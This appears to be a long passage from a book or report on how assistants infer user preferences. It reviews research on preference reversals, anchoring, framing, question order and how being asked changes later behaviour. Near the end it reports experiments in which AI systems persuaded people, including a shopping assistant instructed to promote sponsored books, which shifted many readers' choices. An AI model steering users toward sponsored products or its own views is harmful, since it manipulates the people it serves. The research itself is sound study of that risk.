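The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that any of this mattered for economics. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tried to rule out as many possible explanations as they could, including weak incentives, indifference, confusion and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. Some participants made hypothetical decisions and others played for money. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% priced the riskier one higher when the stakes were hypothetical, and 70% did so when the money was real.

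Later modelling has cast doubt on the measure behind that comparison, so the increase may mean little. But the reversals clearly persisted. Collins and James (2015) describe them as robust to every variation that Grether and Plott tried.

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman then tested which answer caused the reversal by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. This person would also choose between each bet and a sum between the two prices, such as $5. Together, these two extra choices have four possible results.

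| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | What went wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | The price of the riskier bet was too high | 65.5% |
| $5 | Safer bet | The riskier bet's price was too high and the safer bet's too low | 18.4% |
| Riskier bet | $5 | The choices go round in a circle | 10.0% |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | The price of the safer bet was too low | 6.1% |

Overpricing of the riskier bet played a part in 84% of reversals. Only 10% of reversals involved circular choices, and the choices in the other 90% fitted a single ranking of the two bets and the cash. The reversals persisted under a payment rule in which only the order of the two prices mattered, which made it unlikely that the selling procedure caused them.

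We can't tell from these answers which method of asking reveals what a person wanted. People may have a stable ranking that they express when they choose and distort when they have to put it in dollars. If so, an assistant would only need to ask for choices and avoid asking for numbers. But a price is "too high" here only by comparison with a choice. The same data would support calling the choice too cautious, and people in the second Oregon experiment had largely ignored the size of the prize when they chose.

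### A price from a social security number

Bets are complicated and few people have practice pricing them, but wine, chocolate and computer accessories are more familiar. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six such products to 55 business students. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an arbitrary identifier. They then stated the most they would pay for each product. These decisions were real, because each student could end up buying one of the products.

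Students with higher digits offered more for every product, although the digits should have had no effect. This is an anchoring effect, in which people's next answer shifts towards a number they have just considered. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
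| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Each fifth of the 55 students contains only about 11 people, so the ratios are imprecise. The gap between the upper and lower halves of the class was smaller, with offers 57% to 107% higher in the upper half. Yet the students agreed about which products were better. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one.

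The researchers also tested something with no shop price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound played through headphones, because the students could have had fixed values for the products and used the digits only as a clue to an uncertain shop price. People heard a sample first, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine later trials, the 10-cent group demanded an average of about 40 cents per sound and the 50-cent group about 60 cents. The gap did not close with experience, but both groups demanded more for longer sounds, in the same proportions.

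Another version used ten times as much money and replaced the researchers' figure with three digits of each person's social security number. People with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76. At the end, everyone ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The digits did not affect this ranking. People seem to have had a fairly stable dislike of the sound but no stable way of expressing it in dollars.

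### Why orderly answers can mislead

The results have a simple structure. Suppose the price a person names for x seconds of noise is

price(x) = m × r(x)

where r(x) says how bad that length of noise is compared with others, and m converts badness into money. The first question fixes m, more or less by accident. Later answers keep to it. In the trials with nine sounds, the average price was 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty and 66 cents for sixty. Dividing one of a person's prices by another gives r(60) ÷ r(10), for example, and m drops out. However many prices the person names, the ratios between them will look sensible, and they will contain no sign that a different first question would have doubled every price.

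Ariely and colleagues could detect the arbitrary part of people's answers only because they gave different people different starting numbers. An assistant talking to one user has only one set of answers, all with the same arbitrary part, and its confidence grows as those answers prove consistent. The researchers give the example of a person whose maximum price for an average wine could be anywhere from $5 to $30. Asked whether they would pay $25, this person could reasonably say yes or no. If they say yes, they will certainly pay $25 for a better wine, because they have already accepted that price for the average one. Their choices then satisfy the usual tests of a rational preference, but only because they remember their earlier answer.

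The order of questions can make this effect larger. In the high-stakes version, some people priced a series of increasingly long sounds and others a series of increasingly short ones. Both groups priced the five-minute sound second, but those who had started with a shorter sound asked for $5.56 and those who had started with a longer one asked for $3.65. In a further experiment, people considered three different sounds along with offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, either in that order or reversed. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three offers, so an ideal Bayesian who treated them as information would have asked for the same amount in either order. People who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and people who began with 90 cents asked for 63. The first offer still had more influence than the most recent one, even though it had come with a different sound.

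This limits how well consistency can test for a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of one: it stays the same over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. People in the sound experiments easily met the last of these, because their prices fitted together, but most would have given different prices after a different first question. The other three signs are harder to meet, but an assistant can rarely check them in a short chat.

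### How people construct a preference

The constructive theory is an attempt to explain both the arbitrary part and the orderly part. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out the range of views in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation*, subtitled "Is there anything in there?" At one end is the view that people have articulated values, so they know what they want on almost any question and a researcher needs only to ask clearly. At the other end is the view that people have only basic values, such as comfort, fairness or thrift, and must work out what these imply when a new question comes up. In between is the view that people have settled some parts of a question and not others.

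According to the theory that preferences are constructed, working out an answer takes effort, so people use shortcuts. Bettman, Luce and Payne describe several in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998). Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat with a 50-minute commute and a more expensive one with a 30-minute commute. If they weigh price and commute together, they may decide that the saving makes up for the longer journey. If they first rule out every flat more than 40 minutes from work, they reject the cheap flat without considering the saving. They can therefore choose different flats even though they care about money and time in both cases. Which shortcut people use depends on how many options there are, how the information is laid out, and their goal, which may be to make an accurate choice, an easy one, one that avoids painful trade-offs, or one they can justify to somebody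 else.

Preference reversals fit this picture. Pricing a bet makes it easy to rely on the prize, while choosing between bets encourages people to compare the risks. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that the difference gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". Another said that the value of the riskier bet changed when he saw it alone, because he was no longer comparing it with anything. In his 1995 review, Slovic concludes that, in general, the method of asking is part of what forms the preference.

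The theory still allows people to have some preferences before they are asked. Bettman, Luce and Payne accept that people who know a product well may remember what they like. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values where they had personal experience, a reason to think the matter through, and few consequences to weigh against each other. Someone who drinks coffee every morning, for example, can remember whether they like sugar in it. People can also construct the same answer every time if they use the same shortcut and notice the same things. A flat hunter who always considers the commute first will seem to have a fixed preference even if they construct their answer each time.

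These allowances make the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because researchers could explain any stable answer by saying the person was familiar with the subject, and any unstable answer by saying they weren't. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure familiarity separately and predict which answers will change. They also need to specify what is familiar. The business students knew what chocolate tasted like, but they had probably never had to work out the most they would pay for it. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up to the social security number study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people may not reliably know whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. This is a much stronger claim than that people can't put a price on the experience, and the stable ranking of annoyances in the earlier experiment is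 some evidence against it.

### Preferences that take practice to find

Plott later proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996. He accepted that inexperienced people often answer inconsistently, but denied that these answers show what they want. His hypothesis holds that people do have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. At first they act on impulse and with little understanding of the task. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices begin to reflect what they value. Later, they learn to take account of how other people will behave. On this view, the Oregon students were at the first stage, and their reversals were beginners' errors, like those of a chess novice who wants to win but plays badly.

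The hypothesis predicts that reversals should fade with the right sort of experience, which the constructive theory doesn't obviously predict. There is good evidence that reversals do fade this way. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, studied the effect under markets and incentives and, as Collins and James acknowledge, made reversals less frequent. In a separate set of sealed-bid auctions, people's opening prices produced the familiar reversals, but by the end the inconsistencies were significantly smaller in dollar terms. In some other experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went equally in both directions, as random errors would.

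It is less clear that people in these markets were discovering preferences they already had. Ariely and colleagues point out that Cox and Grether's bidders adjusted their bids in response to the market price, which carried information about other people's bids. They auctioned the annoying sounds to groups of six to eight people. In some groups, everyone had first considered an offer of 10 cents, and in the others, an offer of one dollar. Bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, but the price each group settled on still depended on the starting number. For a sixty-second sound, people who had started from 10 cents bid 67 cents on average, while those who had started from a dollar bid $2.11.

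A larger experiment in Amsterdam suggests that markets can move people's valuations even without an anchor. The researchers had 316 students price a bottle of wine, trade in groups of two or eight, and price it again. A student's price differed from the group's average by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards. If trading had only helped students discover their own taste in wine, there would be little reason for their prices to move towards those of whoever happened to be in their group. However, the students may have been learning what the wine would cost in a shop and adjusting their selling prices accordingly.

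So less inconsistency after practice is compatible with both theories. The discovered preference hypothesis also requires that people who start from different places reach the same answer after enough experience. That seems plausible for things people use often and can judge by their results, such as a mattress or a route to work. In the sound auctions, people heard the noise and got repeated feedback about prices, but their starting points still affected their bids after nine rounds. Many more rounds might have made the bids converge.

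### Preferences that people have not yet noticed

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar known for his own research on constructed preferences, gave a different answer in 2008. *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* argues that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions to like some things and dislike others. These can exist before a person has encountered the product or has words for what they like about it. Someone who has never compared pillows doesn't know whether they want a medium one, but they will still sleep better on some pillows than on others, however a salesperson words the question.

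Simonson also questions how researchers have gathered their evidence. They typically vary something about the question, measure how much the answers change, and, if they do change, report that people construct their preferences. But an average can move by ten percentage points even when most people would have chosen the same thing under either version, and the experiments aren't designed to find out why they would. Experiments that look only for the effects of context will find them, but reveal little about the part of a preference that context doesn't change.

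This reply is persuasive about things people experience through their bodies. The pillow buyer has no preference to report, but some pillows will still suit their neck better than others. This is of limited help to preference inference, because an inherent preference that the user has not noticed will not reliably show up in what they say. An assistant would have to let the user try the pillow, or predict from other evidence whether they would like it. Simonson's argument is also weaker when later experience cannot settle which option was better. For example, people choosing between a higher salary and more free time can live with either choice and come to defend it.

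### Smaller effects in later experiments

The most direct challenge to the social security number result comes from later experiments, which often found much weaker effects. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the sound experiment in 2014, the anchor had a weaker effect than in the original. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) ran similar tests with other goods and found no significant effect. In the Amsterdam experiment, each student rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the wine for that amount, and then named their own lowest price. The rolled price was plainly uninformative about the wine's value. The fifth of students with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparable groups in the social security number study had differed by a factor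 of two or three.

Other evidence supports the effect more strongly. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) combined earlier data on willingness to pay with new replications and found that anchoring generally persisted when the procedure changed, although it was weaker than in the 2003 experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports that people who had seen a high number gave answers that were on average about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who had seen a low one. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

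That average, however, covers all sorts of numerical judgements, including estimates of facts. The same analysis found smaller effects, or none, when the number was random and when people had a financial incentive to answer well. The social security number experiment had both features, so its threefold differences in what people would pay for a keyboard look like an exception. When the number is random and the product is familiar, the effect is probably small. It is likely to be larger when the number seems meaningful. If a shopping assistant asks "Would you pay $80?", the figure is much more like a hint about the going rate than the last two digits of an identity number are, so some of the user's response to it will be reasonable.

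### How much of a preference is there beforehand?

The weaker replications reduce the estimated size of the arbitrary part, but they don't affect the evidence for reversals, which does not depend on random numbers. People reversed their preferences in the laboratory, in a casino and in an experiment that two economists had designed to eliminate reversals. Practice in a market can reduce reversals, but people have had no such practice with most of the decisions they bring to an assistant. Somebody choosing a pension, a first pair of hiking boots or a treatment for a new illness is at the first of Plott's stages. Even if the user has a consistent preference to discover, a conversation of five questions will usually end before they discover it.

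A wine buyer whose acceptable prices run from $5 to $30 has a real preference before anyone asks, because they will buy the wine at $3 and refuse it at $60 however the question is put. Between $5 and $30, their answer depends on what happens to be in their mind. The defenders of prior preferences are therefore right about prices outside the range, while the constructive theory is right about those within it, and the remaining disagreement is about how wide such ranges are. The range may be almost zero for how much sugar a coffee drinker likes. For how much prize money people would give up for a safer bet, it is wide enough that they contradict themselves within an hour.

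The range matters for Bayes' rule because a "yes" is different evidence at different prices. If the assistant asks about a price below $5, the buyer already had an answer, and the standard update is correct. If it asks about $25, the buyer had not settled on "yes" beforehand, and saying it makes later answers that agree with it more likely. An assistant that treats each of those later answers as new evidence counts the effect of its first question several times. People's rankings tend to be firmer than their prices, as long as one option is plainly better on the feature they are comparing. Nearly everyone wanted the rare wine more than the average one. But an assistant has little reason to ask about such an obvious ranking, and expected information gain is designed to favor questions whose answers are hard to predict.

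## Does the way a question is asked change the answer, and does the change last?

A wine buyer who would accept any price from $5 to $30 might say yes or no to $25 depending on how an assistant asks. The buyer may then forget the conversation and be just as undecided the next day, in which case the assistant has recorded a misleading answer. But the buyer may instead start to think of $25 as a normal price for a bottle, which would mean the assistant has changed what the buyer wants.

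These effects belong in different parts of the mathematics. If wording changes only the answer, two versions of a question, q₁ and q₂, have different answer models for the same user type:

P(yes | u, q₁) ≠ P(yes | u, q₂)

A developer who knew the size of the difference could correct for it. But if the question changes the person, the model also needs a rule for how types change, which the tutor's model lacked. Correcting the answer model isn't enough, because the user may be truthfully reporting a preference that the question has just created.

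Experimenters can tell the two effects apart with a delayed test. Suppose two groups are asked a question in different wordings, and a week later everyone answers an identically worded question or makes a real purchase. If the groups still differ, the effect of the wording lasted beyond the first answer.

### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same problem in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance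 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

This is a framing effect, in which different descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently. Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

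Later studies found the same effect, though it was usually smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to about 6,300 people in 36 samples. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original study. It was about the same size inside and outside the United States, and online and in the laboratory. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports percentages from an earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* has answers from 42 countries.

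| Source | Chose the sure programme ("saved") | Chose the sure programme ("die") | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original students | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of similar problems | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| COVIDiSTRESS survey | 66.2% | 36.5% | 29.7 |

Suppose an assistant uses a question like this to find out whether a user is cautious. It starts from even odds and uses the tutor's figures, assuming that 90% of cautious people and 20% of everyone else choose the sure option. A sure choice then raises its probability of "cautious" to 0.82, and a risky choice lowers it to 0.11. It would have classed 72% of the original students as probably cautious if it had asked the question in terms of lives saved, but only 22% if it had asked in terms of deaths. Under either wording, it would have assigned the same probability to students who made the same choice.

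An assistant has to choose a framing whenever it describes an option, even if it has no reason to prefer one. For example, a travel assistant can say that travellers make a connection four times out of five or that one in five misses it.

Kühberger doubts that framing effects show people to be irrational. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the risky option includes both possibilities. In a 2001 experiment, the political scientist James Druckman described the sure option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 dying, and the effect disappeared. Listeners may also learn something from a speaker's choice of words. Someone who calls a glass half full suggests they expected it to be emptier, and "200 saved" can likewise suggest that 200 is a good result.

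If this is right, an assistant can avoid much of the problem by stating both sides of every option, for example that the connection works four times out of five and fails once. But the standard calculation is still flawed, even if users are sensible to take the wording as a hint. Their answers then partly reflect the assistant's apparent opinion, and the assistant will count them as evidence about the users.

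Some changes of wording have smaller effects. Kühberger reports that health messages about the benefits of acting and messages about the disadvantages of not acting differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.1 standard deviations. A meta-analysis of 25 studies of food descriptions (such as "80% lean" or "20% fat") found a large effect on people's attitudes, 0.82 standard deviations, but almost none on what they intended to do, 0.05. The effect on attitudes also shrinks or vanishes when people can try the product. An assistant that asks users to rate a description may therefore pick up a difference that could shrink or disappear once they try the food.

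### Order, answer buttons and separate questions

The order of questions can change the answers even when the wording stays the same. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) asked Americans whether their country should admit communist reporters and let them send news home. More people said yes if they had just been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. People who had claimed this right for their own side may have felt obliged to grant it to the other. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with North Korea (or another suitable country) in place of the communist countries and found an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. That would be a gap of about 15 percentage points if opinion were evenly split overall.

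An assistant helping someone write house rules for a shared flat can ask first whether the flatmates should keep quiet while the user works, or whether the user would keep quiet for them. If it picks each question by expected information gain, the order also differs between users, because each question depends on the user's earlier answers. Two people with the same views about noise could end up with different records because one of them had mentioned working from home.

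The answer options offered can also change the answer. In 1985, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's options ranged from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. The other group's ranged from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. Klein and colleagues repeated the study and found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the original. People seem to take the options as a guide to what is normal and place themselves accordingly.

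A shopping assistant does something similar when it offers buttons for choosing a budget. "Under $50", "$50 to $100" and "over $100" suggest a lower typical budget than buttons that start at "under $150". But the television experiment is weak evidence that people construct preferences, because wording can also change an answer when someone only vaguely remembers a fact. The viewers had watched a definite amount of television before anyone asked, and the options affected their estimates of it.

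Even the choice of verb can change the answer. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when asked if the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked if it should forbid them. At least 16% would therefore neither allow nor forbid the speeches. Klein and colleagues found a much larger effect, of nearly two standard deviations. A user who says no when a travel assistant asks "Should I rule out flights with a stopover?" might also have said no to "Should I include flights with a stopover?" The wording would then determine whether the search includes those flights.

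Assistants usually ask about one thing at a time, and this can lead people to choose combinations that they would never choose as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together:

| Decision | Sure option | Risky option | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Win $240 | 25% chance of winning $1,000 | Sure option (84%) |
| Loss | Lose $750 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | Risky option (87%) |

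When people chose between a sure gain and a risky gain, and also between a sure loss and a risky loss, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. A holiday planner that asks about the flight, then the hotel and then the insurance may similarly collect three honest answers that add up to a trip the user would reject.

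Questions that begin with "if" have a related problem. In another experiment, people had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where they could take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Other people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% chose the chance of $30. One participant in ten played for real money. Similarly, a user who is asked "If you get the job, would you rather have a flat that is certain or wait for a cheaper one?" may forget that the job itself is uncertain.

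An assistant's conversational style is also part of how it asks. Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju (2025), in *Should We Tailor the Talk?*, had 30 computer science students search for research papers with two versions of an assistant. One was quick and direct, with frequent questions and buttons. The other was slower and politer, explained its suggestions and asked fewer questions. Students chose better papers with the slower version, particularly in physics, which they knew less well. The study is small, and the versions differed in so many ways that it can't show which difference mattered. The explanations may have helped, since a student who doesn't know what a keyword means can hardly say whether they want papers about it.

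Not every cue changes people's answers. Klein and colleagues also tested whether a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative and whether a faint picture of banknotes made them more supportive of the existing social system, and found neither effect. The effects that replicated mostly came from what the question said, what came just before it or which answers it offered, and an assistant controls all of these.

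### Being asked and acting later

*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) compared households that had been asked in a survey whether they planned to buy a car or a personal computer with households that had not. Asking once raised the rate at which people later bought, but asking repeatedly lowered it among those who had said they were unlikely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product, as one would expect if they had already formed more of their preference.

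Wording alone can't explain this effect, because the outcome was a purchase and not another answer. The survey is also closer to what an assistant does than most laboratory experiments are. It gave no reasons to buy a car and recommended no model. An assistant that asks whether the user is thinking of replacing their laptop this year may make a replacement slightly more likely, and a later purchase will then look like proof that the assistant had identified something the user already wanted.

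Later meta-analyses suggest that the effect is real but small. In 2016 Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of questions about intentions or predictions and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for things that are easy to do and that people think they ought to do. A 2015 review of randomized trials on health behaviour, by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues, put the effect at only 0.09 and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The lower figure is probably the safer guide for one neutral question. An effect that small would rarely matter for one user, but it could matter for a company whose assistant asks millions of people the same question.

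People can also adopt an answer they never gave. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly alter a person's answer, show it back to them and ask about it. In the 2018 article *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this with political opinions. They gave 140 participants a survey and switched some of their answers to the opposite side of the issue. Participants corrected only about half of the switches. When they rated the issues again a week later, their opinions were still shifted toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

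Switching an answer is a much stronger intervention than asking a question, but assistants do something like it by accident. Many summarize what they have understood: "So you'd rather have somewhere quiet than somewhere central." If the summary is wrong and the user lets it pass, the assistant has a false record. If the assistant then asks why quiet matters so much, the user may come up with reasons and start to want a quiet hotel. Checking the summary at the end of the conversation would then not reveal the mistake, because the user would agree with it.

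Recommender systems have long shown users a predicted rating next to where they enter their own. For *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate some films. For some of these films, the site displayed a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes raised or lowered by a star. Users' new ratings shifted towards the displayed prediction. Because users had rated the films before, the researchers could see that they had moved away from an opinion they had already given.

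In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues asked participants to rate a television programme immediately after watching it, so they did not have to rely on an old memory. A displayed rating still pulled theirs towards it. The pull grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the system's prediction. It also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, so they were probably treating the number partly as information. Because the ratings were immediate, the study can't show whether any change in liking lasted. An assistant should ask for a rating before offering a guess, because "I think you'd give this four stars. Would you?" suggests an answer.

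### Five minutes of questions from a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) looked at whether the way a question is asked influences people's answers in the kind of conversation that preference inference relies on. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, it asked yes/no questions, asked open questions or made up examples for people to judge. Another group wrote a description of their preferences without help. Everyone then judged the same new cases.

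The researchers checked whether the questioning had influenced people by comparing the share of "yes" answers to each case in the questioned groups with the share among those who had written a description. The two shares were generally close, so the researchers concluded that the language model had not shifted people's preferences.

The comparison could have detected a large shift in one direction. For example, if GPT-4 had persuaded most people to tolerate theft, many more of them would have accepted the test cases than in the writing group. A framing effect as large as the one in the original disease problem would have been hard to miss. The study found no sign that the model pushed everyone towards its own opinions, which is useful evidence because such a push would be a serious problem.

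The comparison between groups was much less sensitive to small shifts. In the article task, 30 people wrote a description and 92 answered questions. If about half of each group would say yes to a particular article, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points. The email task had even fewer people. Pooling many cases helps detect a small shift, but only if the shift runs in the same direction across them.

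A more basic difficulty is that the share of people who say yes can stay the same while individuals' preferences change. Suppose questions about technology leave 20 people keener on technology articles and 20 others less keen. The share will not move, although 40 people's preferences have changed. If preferences are constructed, we would expect this pattern, because GPT-4 chose its questions in response to each person's answers, so they would not push everyone in the same direction. To detect it, the researchers would have had to record each person's judgements before the conversation as well as after it.

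Writing a paragraph about when theft is acceptable also makes people think about the question, so it could have helped the writing group form a view just as a conversation could. If both activities had changed people's views in the same way, the two groups would still have matched. Because everyone judged the test cases in the same session, the study could not show whether any influence lasted or appeared later.

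Some of the study's other results suggest that people were still working out their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who described the articles they liked rated how well their descriptions covered the important issues at 5.3 out of 7, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. They may have remembered preferences they had forgotten to write down, or formed new ones. People also said that the language model's questions raised considerations they had not thought of before, especially about theft and email addresses.

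A stronger test would randomly assign people to a neutral conversation or to none, then measure their choices weeks later. Tracking how each person changed would also require measuring their preferences beforehand. Those earlier questions could themselves affect preferences, so half of each group would have to skip them.

### When the assistant is trying to persuade

Recent randomized experiments have measured much larger changes after conversations with AI systems, although in most of them the system was trying to produce the change. The experiments show how large these changes can be and how long they last, but they don't estimate the effect of an assistant that only asks what someone wants.

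*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, and 2,782 gave new ratings, typically ten months after the conversation.

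| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

About a seventh of the AI systems' effect remained. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence. The researchers could no longer detect an effect when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on attitudes remained after one month. The studies used different models, so their results do not show a single rate of decline, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within a year and some remains.

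The AI systems seem to have persuaded people mainly through the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 and persuaded people no better than the debaters did. Someone who asks "Do you prefer trains or planes?" makes no claims, so there is little reason to expect neutral questions to produce a shift of 12.9 points. Someone who asks "Given that trains produce far less carbon, which would you prefer?" is making a claim, and that might persuade.

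In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied shopping, which is closer to what preference inference is usually used for. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and randomly made a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, an assistant that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or an assistant instructed to promote them.

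| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% |
| Chat with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% |

The gap between the search page and the neutral chat was small enough to be due to chance, so simply moving the choice into a conversation had no clear effect on how often people chose a sponsored book, even with those books listed first. Persuasion raised that rate by another 34 percentage points. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, earlier tastes can't explain this increase, and at least a third of readers must have chosen a different book because of what the assistant said.

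Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the persuaded readers seemed to value their books about as much as the others. When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The assistant may have made people like the books it promoted, or many of the books may have been about equally appealing already. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether any new preference lasted.

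*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested a kind of conversation that falls between persuasion and neutral questioning. The 400 participants rated their own intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs might be wrong. Half of them then had a conversation in which a language model explained the idea and asked how it applied to their own lives. The others had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The first group's ratings rose by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale, a moderate effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

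The questions did not argue for a position on any particular issue, yet the change lasted at least two weeks. The conversation also taught people that humility is good, which may have encouraged them to describe themselves as humble. Everyone in that group received both the lesson and the questions, so the experiment can't show what the questions would have done alone.

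## Do users answer truthfully and fully?

Even if an assistant's question is neutral and doesn't change what the user wants, the reply is good evidence only if the user knows the answer, is willing to give it, and makes the effort to give it. The tutor's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 are based on the assumption that all three conditions hold.

Any of these conditions can fail. A shopping assistant asks a first-time hiker whether they want deep or shallow lugs on their boots, and the hiker, who has never heard of lugs, guesses "deep." A reading app asks a user what they would like to read more of, and the user says history, although they know they only finish thrillers. A travel assistant lists six districts and asks which the user prefers, and the user taps the first one to get to the prices. The assistants record preferences for deep lugs, history and the first district, and nothing in the replies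 shows that these answers are unreliable.

### Opinions on things people have never thought about

People often give different answers when a survey repeats a question. Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964 and found that, on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered at random, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

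Converse interviewed people three times, two years apart, and found that their first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had simply changed their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less often than answers two years apart. For example, if everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides between one interview and the next, about 65% would be on their original side after two years, but only about 55% after four (0.65² + 0.35², the probability of staying put twice or switching twice).

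A different mixture of people would produce this result. Suppose a share s of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The share who take the same side in any two interviews is then

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

however far apart the interviews are. Agreement of 13 in 20 would make s equal to 0.3. On one question, about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, this model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and Converse put the share with a real opinion at under 20%. It fitted the other questions less well, perhaps because some people had really changed their minds.

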